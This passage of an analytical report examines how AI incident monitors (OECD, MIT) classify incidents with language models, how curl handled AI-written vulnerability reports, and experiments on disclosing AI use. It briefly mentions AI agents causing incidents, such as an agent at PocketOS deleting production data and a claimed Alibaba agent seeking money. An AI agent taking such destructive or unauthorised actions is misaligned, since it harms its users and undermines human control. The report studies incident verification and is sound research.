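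The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* suggests how this could happen. A news service groups articles about the same event. Language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither, then classify each article the same way, and the most common classification among the articles is used. In a separate step, another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. If the explanation came from the classification of a single article and the summary from several, a round-up article in the group would produce this mismatch. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the information from news outlets.

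The label may be correct, since taking processors away from their intended work is arguably harm to property. But the reasons given for it describe other events. The OECD deserves some credit for publishing the explanation, because nobody could have noticed this from the label alone.

There are probably other entries like this one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that the monitor's filters let in composite stories and accounts of possible vulnerabilities. They also warn that articles about the same event may become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. When they wrote, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database, where human editors review submissions, held 1,460 incidents. Policy research also uses the monitor's entries, as in the OECD's *Trends in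 AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*.

Even when humans edit a database, a language model's count of its incidents can mislead. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model estimated two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The researchers found that the 12 entries behind the 2025 estimate were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite stories, one of them based on OpenAI's figures about its users. Nearly all of the apparent increase must have come from the composite stories.

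### MIT's test on ten incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk, cause and severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), written by the tracker's developer, estimates from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal check. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified the same 10 incidents under five schemes, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer. The researchers compared eight models with those agreed answers. For the schemes with ordered categories, they used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

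*weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

The two human raters' agreement on severity scored only 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The score counts each disagreement as the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. Measured this way, their disagreement on severity was 69% of what chance would produce. They scored 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

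Several models matched or beat the human figure on three of the five schemes. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' mistakes and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human figure on all five schemes, and MIT concluded that the models' accuracy was comparable to humans'.

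That conclusion is too strong, partly because MIT compared the humans with each other but compared the models with the answers the humans had agreed on, which are easier to match. Suppose two reviewers agree on six out of 10 incidents, then settle the other four by adopting each reviewer's answer on two. Each reviewer then matches eight of the final answers. A model that matches seven would score above the human agreement figure of six but below either reviewer.

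Ten incidents is also a very small sample. If a model gives the agreed answer on eight of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. An error that affects one incident in 20 has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10. The researchers also improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents on which they then reported success. They acknowledge most of this, call the study a pilot, and plan to set some incidents aside for later tests. A sample of this size can still reveal a gross failure, as it did with the EU risk levels. It also showed that two informed people can disagree widely about how severe an incident was. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues think such disagreement is reasonable because the available categories overlap (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

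There is better evidence that models can label reports about as well as people do. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents, without seeing the model's labels. Of the labels that either person chose, both chose 66%. In a like-for-like comparison, the model's labels overlapped with each person's more than the two people's labels overlapped with each other. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) also found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.76, but its researchers first judged the model's answers, which may have influenced their own. The model's main mistake was to pick work tasks that sounded plausible but belonged to the wrong industry.

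All of these figures measure whether a model reads a report as people would. MIT told its reviewers to use only the reports and ignore anything else they knew about an incident. A reviewer and a model given Jer Crane's first post about PocketOS could therefore agree exactly on the severity of the permanent data loss it described, although Railway later recovered all the data.

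## The curl project and AI-written vulnerability reports

A vulnerability report is a claim that a program contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. The program's maintainers can usually tell whether the claim is true by reading and running the code, whereas nobody outside Alibaba could check the ROME incident this way. Maintainers who receive hundreds of these reports therefore learn how often the AI-written ones are right.

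The best-documented example is curl, a free program and code library that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has blogged about AI-assisted reports since early 2024. The project eventually publishes every report it receives, valid or not, under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Stenberg estimates that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and game consoles, so missing a real flaw could do serious harm. The reports closely resemble red-team write-ups, because in both a tester, often a stranger, claims to have made a system fail, and the people responsible for the system have to decide whether to believe the claim.

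### How the reports changed

In January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg complained that people were pasting curl's code into chatbots and forwarding the output as security reports. He expected that AI would one day find real flaws but knew of no good examples. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) reported that by early July about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, down from around 15% in 2024.

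One report from May 2025 shows how this junk wasted the security team's time. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts it from a talk Stenberg gave at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. The reporter claimed to have found a new attack on curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The submission included a demonstration, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. But the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he spent far too much time on it. Typically, three or four of the security team's seven members looked at each report, spending half an hour to three hours each, and some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

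That same month Stenberg announced that the project had "still not seen a single valid security report done with AI help" (quoted in Willison 2025). This was probably a little unfair to AI-assisted work, even then. Maintainers notice that a report involved AI when the author says so or the writing makes it obvious. A careful researcher who used a model to find a flaw and explained it in their own words would have appeared to be working without AI, so Stenberg mostly recognized AI use in bad reports.

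The first valid report that Stenberg knew had come from an AI tool arrived in August from Google's Big Sleep team, and he remarked that the whole exchange "felt very human". In September Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher, began reporting flaws he had found with AI code analysers. According to Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?*, Stenberg grew curious and asked where they came from. When Rogers told him, Stenberg asked for the whole unreviewed list, which had more than 200 entries. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) writes that the project made about 50 fixes from the list and that few of the remaining entries were completely wrong. Rogers then sent two more lists, with 47 and 158 entries.

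For the next few months, the project received both good and bad reports. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025 mentions six new submissions, two of them plainly slop, but also says that AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The 20 December issue counts twelve submissions through the official channel, none confirmed, and the 27 December issue counts nine, with one confirmed. Over the three weeks, two of 27 submissions were confirmed. A team member who had stopped reading AI-written reports that month would have avoided much of this work, but could have missed all three vulnerabilities.

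The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. By spring, junk reports had almost disappeared and the total number of reports had gone up.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reports that looked AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Less than half the 2025 rate | 15–16% | A few, with no known good ones in January |
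| Early 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | Mostly junk |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% or slightly more | Nearly all reports, mostly of high quality |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | Not given, but 12 confirmed flaws were awaiting release | Nearly all reports, of higher quality than ever |

In late May, Stenberg expected curl to publish at least 60 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with the 81 that the bug bounty found between 2019 and July 2025. The 12 June 2026 newsletter listed 18 vulnerabilities awaiting the next release. In a later post, "ignore the slop", Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent, and that they were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

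When Stenberg asked other maintainers in April whether they saw the same pattern as curl, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did. The poll was informal, and maintainers who hadn't seen it had little reason to answer.

### Why the junk stopped

It is unclear whether ending the bounty solved the problem in a way other projects could copy, because curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a commercial platform for such reports, to GitHub at the same time. Stenberg posted on 4 February that the early data suggested little effect. On 12 February, he wrote in his newsletter that the number of reports was falling, though some slop was still arriving through GitHub.

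On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne because GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed. Stenberg worried that this might bring back the bad reports. Many reports came in, but they were good. The change of platform is therefore unlikely to explain the better quality, which leaves the lack of a reward and better AI tools as the main candidates. Stenberg favours the latter, as he told Elektroniktidningen in *New problem*. The experience of the other projects also supports this explanation, though the lack of a reward may well have discouraged the people who used to submit anything a chatbot gave them.

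AI-written reports to curl became more useful without much change in the signs by which Stenberg recognised them. At FOSDEM he listed those signs: excessive politeness, perfect English, headline-style capitals in the title, bullet points in threes, and far too many words. In the autumn he still said that AI involvement was easy to tell from the language, length and detail. But reports with these signs had gone from nearly always worthless to usually worth reading. The rule "AI prose means junk" fitted the reports curl was receiving in mid-2025, but it would have been badly wrong within a year.

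### An accurate report of the wrong thing

There is an apparent contradiction in these figures. If the reports are typically accurate, why does the team confirm only about one in six?

A vulnerability report can describe a flaw in the code correctly and still be wrong to call it a security problem. In May 2026 the curl project received a scan of its code made with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had said was too good at finding security flaws for general release. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent several hours on them and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. The scan also listed about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found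 hardly any false positives among them.

People, too, have trouble deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in how it checked the certificate of a website whose name begins with a dot. Nobody disputed that the bug existed, but such names are illegal in the internet's ordinary address system, and the team thought the danger too remote to count as a vulnerability. The person who had reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public numbering of vulnerabilities ("CVE" numbers). MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, and then agreed with curl.

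AI incident reports go wrong in a similar way when they attach a poorly supported interpretation to a real event. Jer Crane's database did disappear, and something at Alibaba probably set off the firewall, but the claims that the data was permanently lost and that an agent was seeking money had much weaker support. A reader who asks only whether such a report is true or false will tend to accept or reject the event and the interpretation together.

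### Why disclosure, bans and shaming failed

Before ending the bounty, the project tried several ways of discouraging AI reports by acting on the people who sent them.

In May 2025 the curl project added a question to its submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Anyone who said yes could expect a stream of follow-up questions to prove that a person had thought about the report. By Stenberg's account this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting they had used AI. They had little reason to admit it, since the team could not check the answer, an honest yes brought extra work and suspicion, and a false no carried no penalty. Such a question mainly collects information from honest people, who were not the problem. Today it would be useless even if people answered honestly, because nearly everyone would have to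 say yes.

The project also banned anyone who submitted what it judged to be slop, but HackerOne accounts are easy to make, so a banned user could return the next day under a new name. The platform lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects their report, but this matters only to established researchers. Stenberg says that most of curl's reporters are new to the project, and that many use pseudonyms.

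Public shaming had some effect, though not enough. Stenberg kept a public list of the worst reports, which had 21 entries by July 2025. Many of the people on it seem to have believed they were helping, because a chatbot had told them they had found a serious flaw. Fear of exposure does not deter someone who thinks he is right. The list did nearly deter Rogers, who told Elektroniktidningen that he could see the bugs in the code himself but hesitated to report them in case he was wrong and ended up in the "hall of shame". He had a career in security and a reputation to protect. Shaming frightens people roughly in proportion to how much reputation they have, so it was most likely to discourage the people curl most needed to hear from.

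Some people suggested charging reporters a fee. One reader under Brockmeier's article proposed $10 per report, with $20 back if the report was real. If the $10 is not also refunded, a reporter breaks even only when half of their reports succeed. Curl confirmed 16% of reports in spring 2026. At that rate, the average reporter would lose nearly $7 per report, so the fee would deter many good reporters unless accepted bugs also earned the $20. Stenberg thought a charge was hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one.

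All of these measures were meant to reveal something about the author or make the author more careful. Curl's present policy has largely dropped both aims. The project asks people to explain themselves briefly in a "human voice" and not to paste in massive AI-generated explanations, but it doesn't ban AI use or require people to declare it. The stated reason is the burden on the maintainers who read the reports.

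### The price of rejecting AI prose

In the summer of 2025, a curl maintainer could understandably have wanted to delete any vulnerability report that sounded like a chatbot. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on how many of those reports described real vulnerabilities.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 reports, five are real. Sixty look AI-written, and only one of those is real. A team that rejects all 60 unread reads the other 40 and finds four of the five flaws. If each report takes three people half an hour to read, the low end of Stenberg's estimate, the rule saves 90 hours of work but misses one flaw. That trade is tempting, and perhaps reasonable, for volunteers with three hours a week. In this batch, AI-like style is also evidence that a report is false, since 59 of the 95 false reports (62%) look AI-written, compared with one of the five real ones (20%).

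Now suppose good researchers start using the same tools. Of the next 100 reports, 50 are real, and 80 look AI-written, including 40 of the real ones. Rejecting every report that looks AI-written now saves the team 80 readings but misses 40 flaws. That is two readings saved for each flaw missed, down from 60. The style no longer helps distinguish real reports from false ones, because 80% of each group look AI-written.

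Curl's situation in late 2026 is more extreme in one respect. If all 100 reports look AI-written and 16 describe real vulnerabilities, a team that skipped AI-looking reports would read none of them and miss all 16, along with many ordinary bugs.

The worst feature of such a rule is that nothing in the team's own experience would warn it that it was rejecting valid reports. People remember a wrongly accepted report because it wastes an afternoon, but nobody looks again at a wrongly rejected one, and the flaw stays in the software until someone else finds it. The team would keep seeing the time the rule saves without seeing the flaws it causes them to miss.

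The count of lost flaws also gives every flaw equal weight, regardless of severity. On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that she had found with the company's new code scanner, which Stenberg presumes uses its AI models. In one unusual kind of interrupted upload, curl reused a piece of memory after releasing it, and by then a malicious server could have filled that memory with its own instructions. In principle this let the server run code on the user's machine, though Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be extremely difficult and a crash is more likely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. That release, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and this was the only one the team graded as high severity. The project had published only two others at that grade since 2021.

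When people tell Stenberg to ignore the slop, he answers that "ignoring real vulnerabilities because they were found by AI" leaves users vulnerable. That is right for curl now, but the argument would have been weaker in June 2025, when he knew of no real vulnerabilities that AI had found.

### Tests of the claim itself

Stenberg tells people who report vulnerabilities that how they found a problem rarely matters. He wants a reproducer, a self-contained script or piece of code that the team can run to see the flaw occur. Tong supplied one as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on another machine.

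A reproducer has to be run. The fake HTTP/3 report came with something that looked like a demonstration and with debugger output to match, and anyone who merely read these would have been impressed. Running the code would have exposed them, and so would a search of curl's source for the function they mentioned, which takes seconds. It makes sense to do the cheap checks first:

1. Does the code that the report describes exist in the current version?
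2. Does the documentation already mention the behaviour?
3. Does the reproducer do what the reporter claims?
4. Could the result harm anyone who uses the software normally?

A model can help with the first three, but the last is a judgement, and most of the disagreement is now about it. Stenberg complains that AI tools try endless strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, and that people then report it as a vulnerability. A reproducer for such a report works perfectly, even though, as he objects, no real application would ever use those combinations.

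Suppose that, in the first invented batch, four of the five real reports have a working reproducer, as do two of the false ones, whose authors have demonstrated some harmless or documented behaviour. In the second batch, 45 of the 50 real ones have it and so do ten of the others. The two rules then compare as follows:

| Batch of 100 reports | Rule | Reports left to assess | Real flaws found | Real flaws lost |
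|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 real | Reject AI-looking text | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 real | Require a working reproducer | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 real | Reject AI-looking text | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 real | Require a working reproducer | 55 | 45 | 5 |

The figures are made up and leave out the time it takes to run the reproducers, but the difference between the rules doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Honest reporters start using language models for all sorts of reasons, and each time one does, another real report is rejected under a rule against AI prose. Under the reproducer rule, a real report is rejected only when the reporter can't make the flaw happen.

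Rogers's tools read the source code without building or running the program, which let them find mistakes in rarely used parts of curl that ordinary testing seldom reaches. One memory leak had been visible in the code for over a decade. If curl had strictly required a reproducer with every entry, it might have missed many of those 50 fixes. Stenberg evidently decided that a list from someone who had already sent in an accurate report was worth looking at without one, and the results supported his decision.

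Writing a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, so including one showed that someone competent had put in the hours. Long, well-organised reports gave a similar impression. Stenberg says that with AI a reproducer now takes "just a prompt or two", so it has become much weaker evidence of effort, as has good prose. It is still just as useful as a test, because the team can run it on their own machine and see whether the flaw occurs.

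Stenberg also asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, in a few sentences, to check that they understand the flaw. The team couldn't enforce this, since a model can write a short paragraph too and detectors are least reliable on passages that short. The advice is still useful, because reporters who try and fail learn that they aren't ready to submit. He asks them to stay available for questions too. When maintainers asked questions about the early junk reports, they often got an apology and more nonsense, evidently because the reporter was pasting the question into a chatbot and sending back the answer.

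Filtering out false reports does not remove the work when most reports are worth acting on. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending nearly all of his days on security reports, and his wife worrying about his hours for the first time. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, apart from its duties to paying customers. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Attackers can also read public reports, so the most severe flaws are still reported privately. Both measures have drawbacks, but they treat reports the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them.

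### When nobody can run it again

Much of curl's advantage comes from old versions of its code remaining available unchanged. Anyone can download the exact version in which a flaw appeared and run the reproducer on it, even years later. An incident with an AI agent is harder to reproduce because it depends on the model, its instructions, the tools and files it could reach, and often a good deal of chance. The company may also have changed or withdrawn the model since. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the data needed to repeat the incident faithfully.

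Within AI safety, curl's practice transfers best to red-team write-ups, because the testers set up the failure themselves. They can publish the prompts, the model's version and settings, the test environment, and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters more than it does for curl. Suppose an agent does something alarming in 2% of runs. Someone who repeats the test 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing it, and would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failed attempt to reproduce an AI finding is therefore often weak evidence against it. If a write-up gives only the most dramatic transcript, readers can't tell how many failed attempts would count as strong evidence against the finding.

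Rerunning an accident can show at most that an agent of that kind is capable of the behaviour, not that the behaviour happened on the day in question. Some simpler checks still work, such as searching curl's source for the function a report names. A similar check, looking for quotations in the blog post they were supposed to come from, would have caught the errors at Ars Technica. If an incident report names a company, a server, a time and a specific command, readers can look these up, whoever wrote the sentences. The lack of such details in a report of an unnamed firm's agent "going rogue" is a better reason to doubt it than its style.

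The improvement in curl's reports is also a limited guide to the future of AI incident reports, because it came from AI tools getting better at finding flaws. A person who reports an AI incident has usually witnessed the event, or claims to have, and uses the model only to write it up. Better models may produce fewer errors in the writing, but they can't make the witness more honest, and they would make a hoax more convincing. The proportion of true reports among AI-written incident accounts could therefore rise or fall.

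Stenberg could see the reports improve because his team reached a verdict on each one, and the published record lets others check his account. Most AI incident reports never get a verdict because nobody has the job of finding out whether they are true. Without verdicts, it would be hard to tell whether a reader's distrust of AI-written accounts of misbehaving agents is justified, as a curl maintainer's would have been in June 2025, or outdated, as it would be for a maintainer who never noticed that the reports had improved.

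## Experiments on how disclosure of AI use affects trust

Most readers of an AI incident report can't test its claims as curl's maintainers can, so they have to decide how far to trust its author. An honest reporter might hope to earn that trust by disclosing whether and how they used AI. In most experiments on disclosure, people trusted an author who disclosed AI use less, though in one they seemed to trust the text more. These results conflict less than they appear to, but honest reporters still have an incentive not to disclose their AI use.

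### The penalty for admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Disclosure still lowered trust when it said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output.

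Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector, than when users disclosed it themselves. Ober gives no figure for the extra drop.

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, argue that people who disclose AI use lose trust because they lose legitimacy, the sense that their conduct is proper for the setting. Others expect certain work to come from a human, so the disclosure first strikes them as unusual. They then wonder whether the person is committed to the job and whether the work reflects that person's own judgement.

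To test this, the researchers asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a dismissal notice from the managing director to a coworker. One group saw that ChatGPT had drafted the notice, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. Dividing the difference by the typical spread of the answers (the standard deviation) gives the usual measure of effect size:

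*d = (2.81 − 2.38) ÷ 0.945 ≈ 0.46*

This is a moderate effect. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no disclosure would be more trusting about 63% of the time.

In the experiment, disclosure lowered trust, but Schilke and Reimann caution that the result can't establish the order in which the doubts arose. People also particularly expect a manager to take some trouble over a dismissal notice, so disclosing AI use in a technical report might lower trust less. Participants were asked about the director, including whether they would give him an important task they couldn't monitor, but not whether they believed what the notice said.

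The penalty is an average, and many people don't share the reaction. In a preliminary study, 130 people were given a description of a human resources manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 54 of them had no concerns about it.

In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI wrote and for messages it only helped with. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway that is closer to safety research. In it, 402 Americans without special expertise judged researchers who had delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. When the researcher had used a model, participants trusted them less to oversee future projects and expected their work to be less accurate. Participants did not know whether the researcher had checked the model's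 output. Mirończuk suggests that without evidence of checking, disclosure alone invites people to assume the worst.

Saying that a person checked the work may not help much. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or written from real ones. Some articles carried no disclosure, some a single line, and some a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust and the share of people willing to subscribe, though about two-thirds of participants said they preferred detailed disclosures. With 40 participants, a small negative effect of the single line could easily have gone undetected.

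Both kinds of disclosure also made readers more likely to spend a token to check an article's source. The researchers treat this as a sign of lower trust, although participants said their main reason was interest in the topic. For an incident report, more checking would be good whatever the motive.

Prajod and colleagues also summarise two earlier findings. In one experiment, readers rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate whether the headlines were true or false, so the label did not help them tell the two apart. In another, readers trusted articles with such a label less, even though they rated them accurate and fair, and listing each article's sources reduced the effect. Someone who has to disclose AI use in an incident report may therefore do better to name the logs and witnesses behind it than to promise that a human reviewed everything.

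### AI help that readers don't know about

The penalty seems to come from learning that AI was used, because readers often like AI-assisted prose when they aren't told about it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political questions. Each person rated their agreement with a proposition, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%.

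About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without hearing anything about AI. On scales of 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, the writers 7.8 points more confident, and the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme. The distortion was roughly half as large when the model only improved or rewrote a complete paragraph.

Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained the most with AI help, 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 for those near the top. In an incident report, the same change could hide a witness's doubts even if every stated fact stayed correct.

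The distortion also affected how much real money readers gave writers. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence per paragraph and let them pass any part of it to the paragraph's writer. Readers knew that the sum would triple and that the writer could send some back. They passed on 1.56 pence more when the writer had used AI. The increase was 2.49 pence for paragraphs where AI had changed the writer's image a lot, and 0.58 pence where it had changed it little. In a separate test with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs were also more persuasive.

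Writers who were warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme were no more likely to edit the AI's text than writers who weren't warned. A similar notice on an incident reporting form might also have no effect, although a reporter with a career at stake would probably read more carefully than a volunteer giving an opinion on a survey site.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, found that AI text does well under review when the reviewers don't know its origin. They asked 297 people to edit abstracts of 45 computer science papers. Some abstracts were the originals and others came from GPT-4o, and only some editors knew which they had. Then 159 reviewers compared the edited versions with the originals and accepted between 71% and 77% of the edited versions in each of the four groups. The differences between groups could be due to chance.

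Hazra and colleagues told only the editors, not the reviewers, about the use of AI. The experiment therefore shows that the reviewers had no strong objection to the text itself, but not whether they would have accepted it knowing that AI was used.

### Readers who knew who wrote each abstract

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, varied both who wrote a text and whether readers were told. They prepared three versions of the abstracts of 150 machine learning papers from before ChatGPT: the original, an edit of it by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and a new abstract the model wrote from the rest of the paper. The 69 readers all had some relevant training. The researchers told about half of them who had written each abstract and asked the others to guess.

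The guesses were right 35 times out of 98, when chance alone would give about 33. These readers recognised only three of the 33 abstracts that the model had written by itself. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average trust ratings were:

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| LLM-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| LLM-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency itself is the key to trust, because the average ratings for all three kinds of abstract were significantly above zero among readers who knew the authorship, and none were among readers who had to guess. This overstates the effect of disclosure for the LLM-written abstracts, whose averages in the two groups were nearly the same (0.51 and 0.54), although only one was significantly above zero. Ratings appeared to improve only for the other two kinds,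 one of which was the human-written abstracts, where readers learned that no AI had been involved.

Readers did not visibly penalize LLM editing. When shown all three versions together, 55% of readers who knew the authorship chose the LLM-edited one. Readers who didn't know the authorship had no significant preference.

The two groups also explained their judgements differently. Readers who had to guess the authorship looked for signs of AI writing, and some blamed AI for clumsy phrases that a person had written. Readers who knew the authorship were more likely to ask for numbers and evidence. This may be the best argument for disclosure in incident reports, because readers who know who wrote a report can focus on whether the log supports it.

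### AI systems as readers

Some important readers are now AI models, which the OECD and MIT, for example, use to classify AI incidents. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested how such readers treat disclosure. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and changed only the section on the authors' use of AI. Six AI reviewers then rated the versions, producing 23,652 reviews.

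Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly lower any of the six reviewers' ratings, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Three reviewers marked papers down when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text. All six gave lower average ratings when it said that AI had done everything.

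Even a modest penalty can get a paper near the cutoff rejected. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers rated highest by a single AI reviewer, then switched one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement. Among reviewers with a significant penalty, the switch raised the rejection rate for accepted papers 8 to 18 percentage points above the rate from a second review without the switch.

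Leysen and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Their results suggest, however, that a disclosure should state whether a model only helped with the wording or also worked out what had happened.

### Why disclosure lowers trust in some experiments and raises it in others

The experiments asked different people to judge different things, against different alternatives:

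| Experiment | What people or models judged | Judges | Comparison | Result of disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann, dismissal notice | The author | 94 adults | No mention of AI | Lower trust |
| Niszczota and Conway | A researcher and the expected work | 402 lay people | Delegating to a PhD student | Lower trust and lower expectations |
| Prajod and colleagues | News articles and their publisher | 40 news readers | No mention of AI | Lower trust for detailed statements |
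| Akpinar and colleagues | Research abstracts | 69 readers with relevant training | Having to guess | Higher for LLM-edited text, almost no change for LLM-written text |
| Leysen and colleagues | Research papers | Six AI reviewers | A statement of no AI use | Lower only when AI did most of the research |

The results conflict partly because the warehouse experiment measured opinions of the author, while the abstract ratings were mostly about whether people believed the text. Someone can think less of a manager who lets ChatGPT write a dismissal notice and still believe everything the notice says.

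What readers assume without disclosure probably matters more. A participant who reads a dismissal notice that doesn't mention AI has little reason to think of it and is likely to assume that the manager wrote the notice. Disclosure then replaces that assumption with a less flattering fact. But the readers who had to guess whether abstracts involved AI were already suspicious, if only because the researchers had raised the question. They guessed that a model had written or edited the text in 53 of 98 cases, including 18 of the 32 in which people had written the abstract without AI. Disclosure settled the question for these readers, often with a better answer than they had feared.

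Expertise could also explain the difference, since people who work in machine learning may mind AI less. But the Arizona experiments found the penalty even among people who often used AI, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to remove it. The readers of abstracts also had less reason to worry, because each abstract summarised a published paper that people had written, and the worst the model could do was summarise it badly. An incident report may not be based on anything comparable.

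### The incentive to keep quiet

For a reporter who cares only about being believed, the choice depends on how likely exposure is. Leaving aside any feelings about honesty, it pays to conceal AI use when:

*chance of exposure × trust lost if exposed < trust lost by disclosing*

If disclosing AI use lowers a reader's trust by 18%, as it did with the investors, and being exposed lowers it by a hypothetical 30%, concealment preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. For most incident reports, the chance will be far lower, because few readers run a detector and a detector may miss the text. A reporter who conceals AI use also keeps whatever extra trust the polished prose brings.

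In an essay for the University of Arizona, the two researchers call whether to disclose AI use a difficult choice. It is hardest on honest reporters, who may have used a model only to translate their notes but would still lose some trust by saying so. If they stay silent and someone finds out, readers may take the silence as a lie and doubt the incident too, though the report is accurate.

Writers may also not feel they are hiding anything. Fang and colleagues gave 727 people short descriptions of someone using AI to write and asked whether disclosure was necessary. The odds of saying yes were 79.7% lower for people in the writer's position than for people in the reader's position. So if 80% of readers thought disclosure was necessary in some case, about 45% of writers would think so.

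That figure applies when the writer gave the AI little direction. When the writer had steered it towards a definite goal, the gap between the two sides almost vanished in the same statistical model. This is a problem for incident reports, because people who paste in some logs and let a model determine what happened are the least inclined to tell their readers, who most need to know.

Punishing disclosure can also make readers worse at spotting false reports. Suppose everyone can see that a group of reports is LLM-drafted, and 60% of the honest reporters admit it but only 20% of the dishonest ones do. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20/60 for the report being false, so a reader who began with even odds should lower the probability that it is false to 25%. The reader would be wrong to trust the report less because of the admission. If honest reporters notice this distrust and admit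 AI use less often, until only 20% of each group does, an admission no longer helps readers identify false reports. Something like this happened at curl, where people soon stopped admitting AI use.

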